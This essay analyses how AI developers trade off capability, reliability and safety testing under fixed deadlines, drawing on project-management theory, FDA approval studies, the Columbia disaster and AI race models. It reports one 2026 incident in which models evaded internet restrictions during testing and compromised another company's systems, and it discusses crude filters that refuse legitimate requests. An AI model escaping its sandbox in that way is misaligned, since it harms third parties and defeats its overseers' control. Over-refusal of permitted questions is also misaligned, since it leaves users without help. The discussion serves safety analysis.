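# What AI developers cut when schedules and computing budgets are fixed

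## What can vary when time and computing power are fixed

AI developers plan a new model around a release date and a supply of chips, and they usually plan more work than the two allow. For example, a hypothetical company with 10,000 chips free for the eight weeks before a launch has about 13.4 million chip-hours of computing power, or compute. One team wants 8 million chip-hours for further training in coding. Another wants 3 million to build a smaller, cheaper version of the model. A third wants 3.4 million to reduce the rate of wrong answers, and the safety team wants 2 million to test for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. The requests total 16.4 million chip-hours, so if the company can't add time or chips, it must cut 3 million chip-hours of work.

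The managers could drop the small version and keep everything else, or take almost the whole cut from the work on wrong answers. Cancelling the safety tests would still leave them a million short. They could also reduce every request slightly without telling anyone outside the company. It is surprisingly hard to find out which of these options companies choose in practice.

### The project triangle and its fourth variable

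Project managers have drawn this problem as a triangle for more than half a century. Its origin is uncertain, but the best-known claim is that of Martin Barnes, a British civil engineer. In *How it All Began*, Barnes (2006) recalls a course on controlling contracts that he designed in 1969. He drew a triangle with time, cost and quality at its corners, and slid a coin around it to show the trade-offs between them. He had in mind a gap that he described in an interview, quoted in a tribute by APM, the British Association for Project Management: cost engineers looked after the money and planning engineers after the time, but nobody was in charge of whether the end product was any good.

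Barnes's triangle included quality from the start. Many later versions replaced quality with scope, the list of things the project must deliver. *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?*, a study of 45 years of project management research, found that writers consistently include time and cost but disagree about what else belongs.

Extreme Programming, a software development method that Kent Beck was promoting in the late 1990s, treats both quality and scope as variables, alongside cost and time. Teams using it release small pieces of software often and replan as they go. Beck and Martin Fowler started from the saying "Cost, time, quality: pick any two", but they explain in *Four Variables* in Planning Extreme Programming that they had to add scope before they could bring a project under control. Beck's rule, given in *Four Variables* in Extreme Programming Explained, is that customers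 and managers may set any three variables, and the development team gets whatever value of the fourth results.

When an AI developer's release date and supply of chips are fixed, its schedule and most of its costs are set before planning starts, which leaves scope and quality to vary. If the chief executive has already publicly promised a list of features, scope is fixed too, and only quality can vary.

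Beck (1999) recommends that the company cut features. *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming* compares planning a release to shopping for groceries with $100. The company picks a date, works out how much the team can build by then, and chooses features until they add up to that amount. Ron Jeffries, in *Scope, Quality, Resources, Time*, argues that scope is the only thing left to vary, because time and resources are probably fixed and quality can move only within narrow limits. But not everyone follows this advice. In a later essay, *Scope Management 101*, Beck remarks that people with power over a project "often pretend to fix all 4 dimensions".

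"Projects under stress often squeeze quality because no one can see it happening," Jeffries wrote on *Four Variables*, a page of an early programmers' wiki. Another contributor asked why quality needed its own heading, since a worse version of a feature is just less of the feature. Jeffries replied that the heading is useful because the swap is sneaky, letting the team look good in public while it sabotages the project in private. This point about hidden cuts to quality is the part of the old software argument that carries over best to AI.

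Beck, however, holds that better quality often makes a project cheaper and faster, up to a point. Fowler (2011), in *Tradable Quality Hypothesis*, explains this by separating external quality, which users can perceive, from internal quality, such as code structure, which they cannot. Neglecting internal quality speeds a team up only briefly, and in his view for far less time than most people think. Similarly, an AI team that skips checks on its training data may lose more time than it saved when a long training run goes wrong.

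### Scope, reliability and safety work

Beck's "quality" is too broad for AI models, because it would put a slow chatbot in the same category as one that helps someone build a weapon. Three narrower terms are clearer. Capability scope is what a release can do and for whom: its features, skills, model sizes and users. Reliability is how consistently a released system does what it is supposed to do, including its accuracy, uptime and stable quality. Safety work is the testing, safeguards, security and research meant to prevent serious harm from a model.

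Whether a company cut reliability work or safety work depends on what the missing work was for, and one bad answer can result from cuts to both. Suppose a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it. The harm may be grave, but the fault is one of reliability, because the system gave a wrong number and the work that would have prevented it is mostly work on accuracy. If the company had also planned a specific test for medical harm and dropped it to meet the deadline, it cut safety work as well.

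When a company withholds a feature because it is dangerous, it reduces scope for the sake of safety. This happened repeatedly in 2026. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) records that in early September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 but restricted access to Mythos 5.1. Google released a cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash only through a controlled-access programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and similar bodies. These restrictions reduced scope because fewer people got the product. They are not evidence that companies cut features under deadline pressure, because the companies might have imposed the same restrictions with more time and computing power.

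The safety filter that blocks harmless requests is the most confusing of these cases. When a chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about overdose thresholds, the filter is a product of safety work, but the refusal is a reliability failure because the system was supposed to help her. A high refusal rate doesn't show that a company did a lot of safety work, since a crude filter is quicker to build than one that can distinguish the nurse from someone planning a poisoning. A developer short of time may well ship the crude filter, and its users will then blame the refusals on too much safety work, although the cause was too little.

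Safety work also differs from safety itself, meaning how much harm actually follows, so showing that a company cut safety work is not enough to show that it made anyone less safe. A company can halve its testing without causing harm if the model is too weak to do damage or if the dropped tests repeated others. More testing does not guarantee less harm either, and harm can occur during testing itself. In 2026 OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) uses the incident to argue for closer outside scrutiny. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, drawing the lesson that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a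 capable and badly behaved model can do damage while its makers are still training or testing it.

### Where a model uses up time and compute

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing and code. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The developer also chooses the model's size at this stage, which determines much of what the model will be able to do and what it will cost to run. Decisions about the scope of pretraining therefore have large effects and are hard to reverse.

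In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage also needs a lot of computing power, but developers can extend it or stop it at almost any point, which makes it a natural stage to adjust when the schedule slips. They can also choose to spend their computing power on small models, as Google often did in 2026. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports one reason: the small Flash models take less computing capacity to modify than the larger Pro models, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. A shortage of computing power can therefore affect a project's scope long before anyone cuts a planned feature.

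Product tuning turns the trained model into something people can use. Staff adjust its tone, when it refuses requests and how it uses tools, and engineers make it faster and connect it to apps. Most reliability work is part of product tuning. It takes staff time as well as computing power, because someone has to find out why the model gets a certain kind of question wrong, fix the problem, and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

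Safety testing in the narrow sense, the search for dangerous abilities and for ways around the safeguards, needs a model close to its final form, which is why much of it happens late in the schedule. It uses compute, because testers must run the model many times, but it uses calendar time even more. With three weeks or less, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators can try basic prompting and look for obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that lets a model show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed. Longer access makes the results more accurate and increases confidence in them, but it also requires more oversight from the company and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the version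 tested differs from the one released.

Release is the shortest stage, and it offers one last chance to adjust scope. A company can open a model to a few customers first, or only to those who pay most. It then has to serve users continuously, and every request takes chip time that could otherwise go to training or testing the next model. Google told investors in the summer of 2026 that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens (fragments of text) a minute for outside developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and that computing supply remained constrained. When supply falls short, users get slow answers, usage limits or outages. Across all the stages, scope takes the largest share of compute, and takes it early. Reliability needs both time and compute from tuning onwards, for as long as the product runs. The safety tests that precede a release depend above all on the last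 few weeks of the schedule.

### How often developers release

Those last weeks now come very often. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon, which Google released on 18 November, as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) covered the Gemini 4 releases on his blog as they came out: Argon, Carbon (at first only for selected cyber defenders), Hydrogen, then Neon. Some of the improvements were small. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and cost about 17 per cent less per task.

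Google was not unusual. In three days at the start of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all put out new models, a pile-up that IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reported under a headline about "model fatigue". Longer counts point the same way:

| Who counted | Which developers | Average gap between major releases |
|---|---|---|
| Segreto, in *The Release Clock* | Seven large developers | 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 |
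| 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic | 73 days in 2023, 18 in 2026 |
| 新智元 | Anthropic alone | 46 days in the first half of 2026, 26 from July to late September |

Neither count is official, and the absolute numbers depend on which companies one includes and what one calls a major release, but the direction is fairly clear.

A testing window of 20 business days takes four calendar weeks. At a pace of one release every 26 days, testers would have to start on each new Anthropic model about two days before the company released the previous one. Companies can overlap the work, though, and frequent releases do not prove that anyone cut anything, because the companies may be getting more done. 新智元 reports Anthropic's own explanation, that AI now helps to build AI: the share of its research and development work that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1 per cent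 in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Leaving out a feature also matters less when releases are frequent, because one that misses this month's model can go into next month's.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a developer cut one variable first would require a plan that predates the pressure to cut, a release date that didn't change, and a record of what was cut in between and in what order. If a company dropped its video feature in the second week and shortened its safety tests in the seventh, it cut scope first. Outsiders almost never see such a record, but they can sometimes compare before and after, such as when a promised feature is missing at launch or testers who had weeks with one model get days with the next. A shorter testing period means less testing only if the number of testers and their tools stayed the same, since a company that doubled its staff or automated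 its tests could do as much in half the time.

The reason for a change matters as much as the change, and it is usually disputed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said that the company's large model Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, but in September Google still listed it as "coming soon". Shao cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they improved too little on the small Flash models. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* says that Google had "silently canceled" the model. In the first account Google missed the date to keep to a performance standard, while in the second it cut scope without announcing it. A company in this position gains little by explaining what happened, and it can drop a feature it never promised publicly with even less evidence for outsiders to find.

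Cuts in safety work mostly come to light when somebody talks about them. The testers who told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks understandably spoke anonymously, because outside testing depends on companies volunteering access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said "you have to stay on their good side". The people who know most about shortened tests therefore risk losing access if they describe them. Independent inspection from inside a company is still rare. METR carried out the first such assessment, with access to a developer's internal systems, in March 2026, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the early ones were brief, involved few evaluators and covered little of the company's activity.

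Reliability failures, by contrast, are obvious to users, who noticed at once when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. A count of known cases would therefore make reliability appear to be what companies cut most often, even if they cut safety tests twice as often.

Companies' accounts of their own delays, including the pauses of 2026, are also slanted. "We needed more time for safety" sounds better than "the training run failed", and outsiders usually cannot tell which is true. Internal records may not show the real reason either. Beck's *Scope Is The Steering Wheel* observes that teams under an impossible deadline have an incentive to lie about their progress and to inflate estimates they expect managers to slash, until nobody knows the real state of the project. In that case, managers may have chosen what to cut without knowing what the cuts would affect.

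## Why deadlines squeeze the work that is hardest to see

Anyone can check whether a company met its launch date, but it is much harder to check whether its safety testing was any good, because testers may find nothing either when the model is harmless or when they ran out of time. Economists and safety researchers have studied for decades how this difference affects organisations. Most of their theories predict that when the deadline is fixed, people take time from the work that is hardest to check, often without anyone deciding that they should. The evidence from other industries is more mixed, and in nuclear power it suggests the opposite.

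### When a company can measure only one of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe an employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

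In the model, the worker spends time t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the unmeasured one. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where x is the measured result, α is the reward for each unit of it and β is a fixed sum. An hour of either task is equally tiring, but only the measured one raises the worker's pay, so the worker spends every hour on it whenever α is above zero. The employer can't reward the unmeasured task too, because there is nothing to base the payment on, and can only lower α. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the product is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a flat wage, with α at zero. Their proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, which is probably true of most safety researchers.

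Home renovations often run late, which can badly disrupt the household, yet renovation contracts rarely include a reward for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a commercial buyer can specify and check quality standards, while a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, so rewarding punctuality might lead to a careless job. By the same reasoning, an AI company can safely reward staff for meeting a date only if somebody can inspect what they did to meet it.

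Often the two tasks compete less completely, and then some reward for the measured one is worthwhile. Its size is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. (The full formula also shrinks the reward when the measurement is noisy.)

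Suppose an extra day of work towards a launch is worth $10,000 to a company but leads staff to drop half a day of safety work. If a day of safety work is worth $16,000, the company gains $2,000 overall, so the reward for speed should be small. If a day of safety work is worth $24,000, the company loses $2,000 and would in principle do better to reward people for being slower. Launch work can also make safety work easier, in which case rewarding the launch work, which is the measured task, increases both.

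A company can measure its safety work in part by counting the tests it ran, but it can't count the dangers that another week of testing would have found. If managers reward staff for the number of tests, staff can run a hundred easy ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting the work into separate jobs, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. An AI developer with a separate safety team has followed this advice, at least in part. But the safety team controls its own effort, not the schedule. If the training team finishes late, the testers get the model late, no matter how the company pays them.

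### A 12-week plan with a late start to testing

A developer with 12 weeks until release might plan 8 weeks of training, 2 weeks of product tuning and 2 weeks of safety testing. If training overruns by 1.5 weeks and the release date holds, the company has 2.5 weeks left for 4 weeks of work. If tuning keeps its full 2 weeks, testing gets half a week, so a 19 per cent overrun in training cuts testing by 75 per cent.

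The company has other options:

| How the company absorbs the 1.5 weeks | Tuning | Safety testing | Change in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all of it from testing | 2 weeks | 0.5 weeks | −75% |
| Takes it equally from tuning and testing | 1.25 weeks | 1.25 weeks | −37.5% |
| Drops a feature that needed a week of tuning, and takes the rest from testing | 1 week | 1.5 weeks | −25% |
| Does a week of testing during training, and takes the loss from the testing that remains | 2 weeks | 1.5 weeks | −25% |
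| Stops training on time and drops the features that needed more of it | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | None |

The 75 per cent figure could understate or overstate how much testing is lost. If testers need two days to set up their tools, cutting the window from ten working days to two and a half reduces actual testing from eight days to half a day, a fall of 94 per cent. On the other hand, a company with enough chips could finish most of its automated tests in two and a half days, though extra chips don't help much with investigating and fixing the failures.

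Testing is vulnerable to cuts mainly because it comes last. Delays in every earlier stage reduce the time left for it, so if tuning also overruns by only half a week, there is no time left to test. This would happen even if managers valued testing and tuning equally, as long as they dealt with each delay as it came and started each stage when the previous one finished.

Testing during training helps, although some results won't apply to the finished model. The company may also use up the time it saves. Moving one week of testing earlier shortens the plan to 11 weeks, and a manager could easily give the spare week to training. If training is then scheduled for 9 weeks and still overruns by 1.5, tuning loses half a week and nobody tests the finished model.

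Dropping a feature saves the most time when managers decide early. Dropping it in week 3 saves training, tuning and testing time. By week 9 the company has already done the training, so dropping the feature saves only the remaining tuning and testing for it.

### Shortcuts that managers can't see

In these examples, the managers know what has been cut from testing. Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, studies cases where they don't, because the people under pressure hide the cut. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, summarised his work in a press release, *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), which describes developers who were late with the software for a new factory. They met the deadline by taking a shortcut that they knew would crash the system later, when their part in it would be less obvious. The software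 failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) presents Austin's model as a game between two developers who work for the same manager. Each faces an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and neither knows the other's situation. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can report the delay or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect. If she reports the delay while her colleague appears to be on time, she suffers career damage of C. If one developer takes a shortcut, both lose Q₁, because poor quality hurts the company's image. If both do, each loses Q₂. C is larger than Q₂, which is larger than Q₁.

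Suppose she expects her colleague to be honest. The colleague will then be on time only if the colleague's own deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − p. She therefore loses (1 − p)C on average by reporting the delay and Q₁ by taking a shortcut, so honesty is better when p exceeds 1 − Q₁/C. With C = 4 and Q₁ = 2, that threshold is 0.5. At p = 0.4, she would lose 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking the shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. At p = 0.6, she would lose only 1.6 by being honest, so she reports the delay.

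This implies, strangely, that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting unrealistic deadlines more often, since nobody looks bad for missing a date that everyone misses. Adding slack, the usual remedy, can increase shortcuts. A company that relaxed its deadlines from p = 0.6 to p = 0.4 would, in theory, go from no shortcuts to shortcuts on 40 per cent of its tasks. Austin's practical advice is to keep two dates, a realistic one for planning and an ambitious one to motivate the developers.

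Basten and colleagues tested the theory on students, with payments that set the threshold at 0.5. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between high and low quality. They took shortcuts on 75 per cent of unrealistic deadlines when p was 0.4, and on 21 per cent when p was 0.9. In the second, 124 students did small programming tasks, and the share fell from 58 to 40 per cent. Shortcuts became less common as p rose, as the theory predicted, but there was no sudden drop at the threshold. The theory also allows a second stable outcome above the threshold, in which both developers take shortcuts because each expects the other to. At p = 0.6 and 0.75, students in the first experiment still took shortcuts more than 40 per cent of the time.

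A manager who raises p reduces the share of unrealistic deadlines that end in a shortcut, but also sets more unrealistic deadlines, so the total amount of bad work can increase. This happened in the programming experiment, the more realistic of the two. According to its counts, shortcuts made up 26 per cent of all rounds at p = 0.4 and 36 per cent at p = 0.9.

Austin's stigma argument probably carries over to AI better than his remedy does. People hate to miss a public launch date, and a team that reports a delay stands out if every other team says it is ready. Shortcuts in safety testing are also easy to hide, because a tester who tries five ways around a safeguard instead of fifty can truthfully write that the safeguard held. Basten and colleagues think Austin's model fits less well where team members talk constantly, since they would know each other's deadlines. Some AI teams may work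 like that.

### Drift over many releases

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the industrial safety researcher Rasmussen explains how an organisation can become unsafe gradually, with no single decision that looks like a shortcut. He pictures an organisation moving within three boundaries. Beyond one it goes bankrupt, beyond another its staff have an unacceptable workload, and beyond the last its work is no longer safe. Management's demands for efficiency push staff away from bankruptcy, and the staff's own wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Together, these pressures move them towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small changes in how they work, and they tend to keep the ones that save time or money.

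People don't notice how close they are to an accident because dangerous systems usually have several layers of defence. When someone breaches one layer, nothing visible happens, so the breach becomes normal. The danger one department faces also depends on what other departments have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen lists decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking that contributed to the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people who made those decisions worked in different parts of the company, at different times, and each was trying to be cost-effective.

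An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the model's output, and watch for suspicious accounts. A team in a hurry might skip retesting the filter because the model refuses such requests anyway. Two releases later, another team might shorten the refusal training because the filter is there. Neither team would see any harm, and each release would treat the previous one's safeguards as normal. With several releases a year and safeguards that interact, this decline could happen much faster than it did in shipping.

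Rasmussen doubts that larger safety margins help much, because people adapt and use them up, as the manager did with the spare week in the 12-week plan. Safety campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He prefers to find the boundary and make it visible to the people working near it. For an AI company, this might mean writing down before training starts which tests must run and which results would block the release.

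His evidence comes from accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the ferries. It leaves out companies that drifted but were lucky, and those that noticed the drift and corrected it. The accidents are convincing evidence of how drift can lead to disaster, but we can't tell from them how often drift happens.

### Drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline

The best numbers on the effects of deadlines probably come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1992 it has collected fees from drug companies and promised faster decisions in return. It aimed to decide on 90 per cent of applications within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months, later 10, for others. No law forces it to meet the deadline in each case, but its funding is at stake. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million that it planned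 to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether drugs approved close to the deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures. KFF Health News reports that 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the most severe kind of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. The difference is large, but it rests on roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful of them would change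 it noticeably.

In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked that deadlines changed the agency's behaviour, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines came in, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the approval rate did not peak in the sixth month. For ordinary drugs, the peak came at 12 months and moved to 10 months when the deadline did.

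Carpenter and colleagues then looked at the later safety record of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a severe new warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Their explanation, which is close to the multitask model, is that a missed deadline is easy to see and threatens the agency's budget, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear.

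One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline anyway. Critics also kept disputing the data. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli repeated the analysis with a cleaned data set and added variables they thought the original had wrongly left out. They found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he was defending his own agency, but Carpenter's earlier corrections show that the agency's complaints about the data had some basis.

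In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoid part of this dispute by studying dates with no official force. In their data from the United States, Europe and Asia, regulators gave 18.64 per cent of all approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. As far as Cohen and colleagues know, none of these countries formally judges its regulators on how many drugs they approve by the end of December, and they think staff were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

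In the United States and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs. The gap was larger in years with a heavier December rush. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and drugs whose application dates made them due in December were no more harmful. Both results are evidence against the idea that difficult cases pile up at the end of the year. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug, but the American results held after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this. They estimate, very roughly, that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they can't say whether patients were worse off overall, because they couldn't count the people who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

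It seems safe to conclude that deadlines make drug approvals bunch together. The bunching probably causes harm, though how much is uncertain. A drug review resembles the last safety check on an AI model because in both, the deadline is visible and the harm comes later. A short deadline may affect AI testers more, because they have to produce most of their results within the testing window, while FDA reviewers read the results of trials that took years. But AI companies can usually correct a mistake faster, by changing or withdrawing a model, unless they have let people download it.

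Both groups of researchers suggest remedies that would preserve most of the speed of drug approvals. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued for relying more on staff and less on deadlines. Cohen and colleagues propose that in January regulators review again the drugs they approved in the December rush, before those drugs go on sale. An AI company could do something similar by releasing a rushed model to a few customers while the testers finish.

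### Proteins, the space shuttle and ordinary software

A study of protein research suggests that companies would need to do more than find a way to measure safety, contrary to what the multitask model might imply. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and which has objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They found that scientists solved the structures of the more promising proteins faster but less well.

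Everyone in the field could see the quality scores, but the scientists who published first got most of the credit, and the scores apparently didn't matter enough to make them slow down. The pattern was weaker among researchers in publicly funded programmes whose jobs depended less on being first. Because these researchers worked with the same kinds of proteins and used similar methods, this difference is the best support for a causal reading. For AI, this means that publishing good safety measurements may not protect safety work unless a poor score has consequences for the company.

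The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* on 1 February 2003, which killed its seven astronauts, fits Rasmussen's account closely. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 earlier missions with usable pictures. Because those shuttles had returned, managers came to treat the problem as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a piece from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket, and NASA kept flying shuttles without giving the event the most serious classification.

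At the time, NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that this commitment may have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes. It was right to be cautious, because one accident can't show what the same managers would have done with a looser schedule. But the investigators had internal emails and could interview the people involved, which is far more than outsiders have for most decisions in AI companies. The engineers who asked for pictures of the damaged wing during the flight didn't get them. Much like AI testers who ask for another week, they couldn't prove there was a danger without the evidence they were asking for.

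Research on ordinary software covers many more projects, with less at stake in each. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila et al., 2020) reviewed 102 papers selected from more than 5,000 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done but did it less well. Researchers reported the effects most often in quality assurance, when a team checks its work. According to DX's newsletter summary, *Time Pressure in Software Development*, one of the reviewers' explanations is that testing comes last in traditional projects. The summary also notes that experts suffer less from time pressure than novices, and sometimes do better.

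Some of the studies that Basten and colleagues cite, however, found that time pressure had no effect on quality or improved it, and others found that moderate pressure was better than either a lot or none. A deadline can stop people from polishing features that nobody asked for. An AI company could therefore shorten a testing period and lose very little if the testers were using the time badly. But most of these studies measure ordinary faults, which are closer to reliability than to the rare and serious harm that safety work tries to prevent.

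### Nuclear plants that became safer under commercial pressure

American nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had mostly been able to recover their costs through regulated prices, but the new owners earned money only when a reactor ran, and critics feared that they would neglect safety to keep it running.

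Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes in safety at nuclear plants that were sold with changes over the same period at plants that were not, using measures such as fires, unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. After they were sold, the plants improved on these measures and produced more electricity. She concludes that the extra output did not reduce public safety, although such studies provide little evidence about the risk of a very rare meltdown.

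The study is a good test of whether commercial pressure has to reduce safety, but not a direct test of deadlines, because the sales put the plants under pressure to produce rather than to meet a release date. One likely reason the pressure didn't reduce safety is that many faults that make a reactor dangerous also shut it down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for each day it is shut down. Careful maintenance protects that revenue, so an owner who wants more output also has a reason to pay for more safety. In the multitask model, this is the case where the fraction is negative.

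Regulation probably mattered too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to close. It also collects records of small failures, which are common enough to count long before a large one happens. An owner who neglected safety would risk a long and expensive shutdown even without an accident. The shuttle programme had no outside regulator with the power to ground it, and its managers treated years of foam damage as proof that foam was harmless. The FDA was itself the regulator, and its own deadline put it under pressure.

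Like the nuclear owners, AI companies have a strong commercial reason to prevent outages, because they lose business as soon as one starts. They have much less commercial reason to do safety work. A model that would help someone make a poison can still answer millions of ordinary questions without a fault, and finding and fixing that danger brings in no extra revenue on launch day. The nuclear result would apply to AI companies only if a serious gap in safety testing stopped them from selling their models, much as a safety fault stops a reactor's owner from selling power.

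## How rivalry between developers changes the choice

Most AI release dates are fixed only because the company is unwilling to move them. A developer that needs three more weeks of testing can usually take them. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large panel of experts, warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

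How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on how long the benefit of being first lasts. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), it may last quite a while. A company that releases early collects users' corrections and unusual requests, which help it improve the model. A company with a better model can use it to speed up work on the next one. And people who have set up an AI assistant around their own habits are reluctant to switch to another.

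Suppose two companies have similar models, and each can release now or spend another month testing. If both wait, each earns $10 million. If both release now, each earns $7 million, because some customers leave when the models fail. A company that waits while its rival releases earns only $4 million. The outcome depends on what a company earns by releasing while its rival waits. If it earns $12 million, each company earns more by releasing now whatever its rival does, so both release and each earns $7 million instead of $10 million. If it earns $9 million, each company earns more by doing what its rival does, so the release date depends on what each expects the other to do.

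Choi and colleagues call the $9 million kind of case a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. In a race to the bottom, each developer lowers its precautions because the others might. This kind of case should be easier to stop than the $12 million kind, since both companies would wait if each trusted the other to wait. In Choi and colleagues' model, premature release becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the companies' technologies become more alike. Similarity matters because an early release takes customers from a rival only if the rival's AI model also turns out to be safe enough to sell, which is more likely when the two AI models are similar.

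They also find cases where companies wait too long, each hoping the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This doesn't seem to be the problem in 2026, since major developers are releasing new models every few weeks.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

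The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but teams' capabilities often differ by several points. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking fewer precautions.

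Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader when

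s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If its lead Δ is less than e, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If its lead is at least e, it chooses complete safety.

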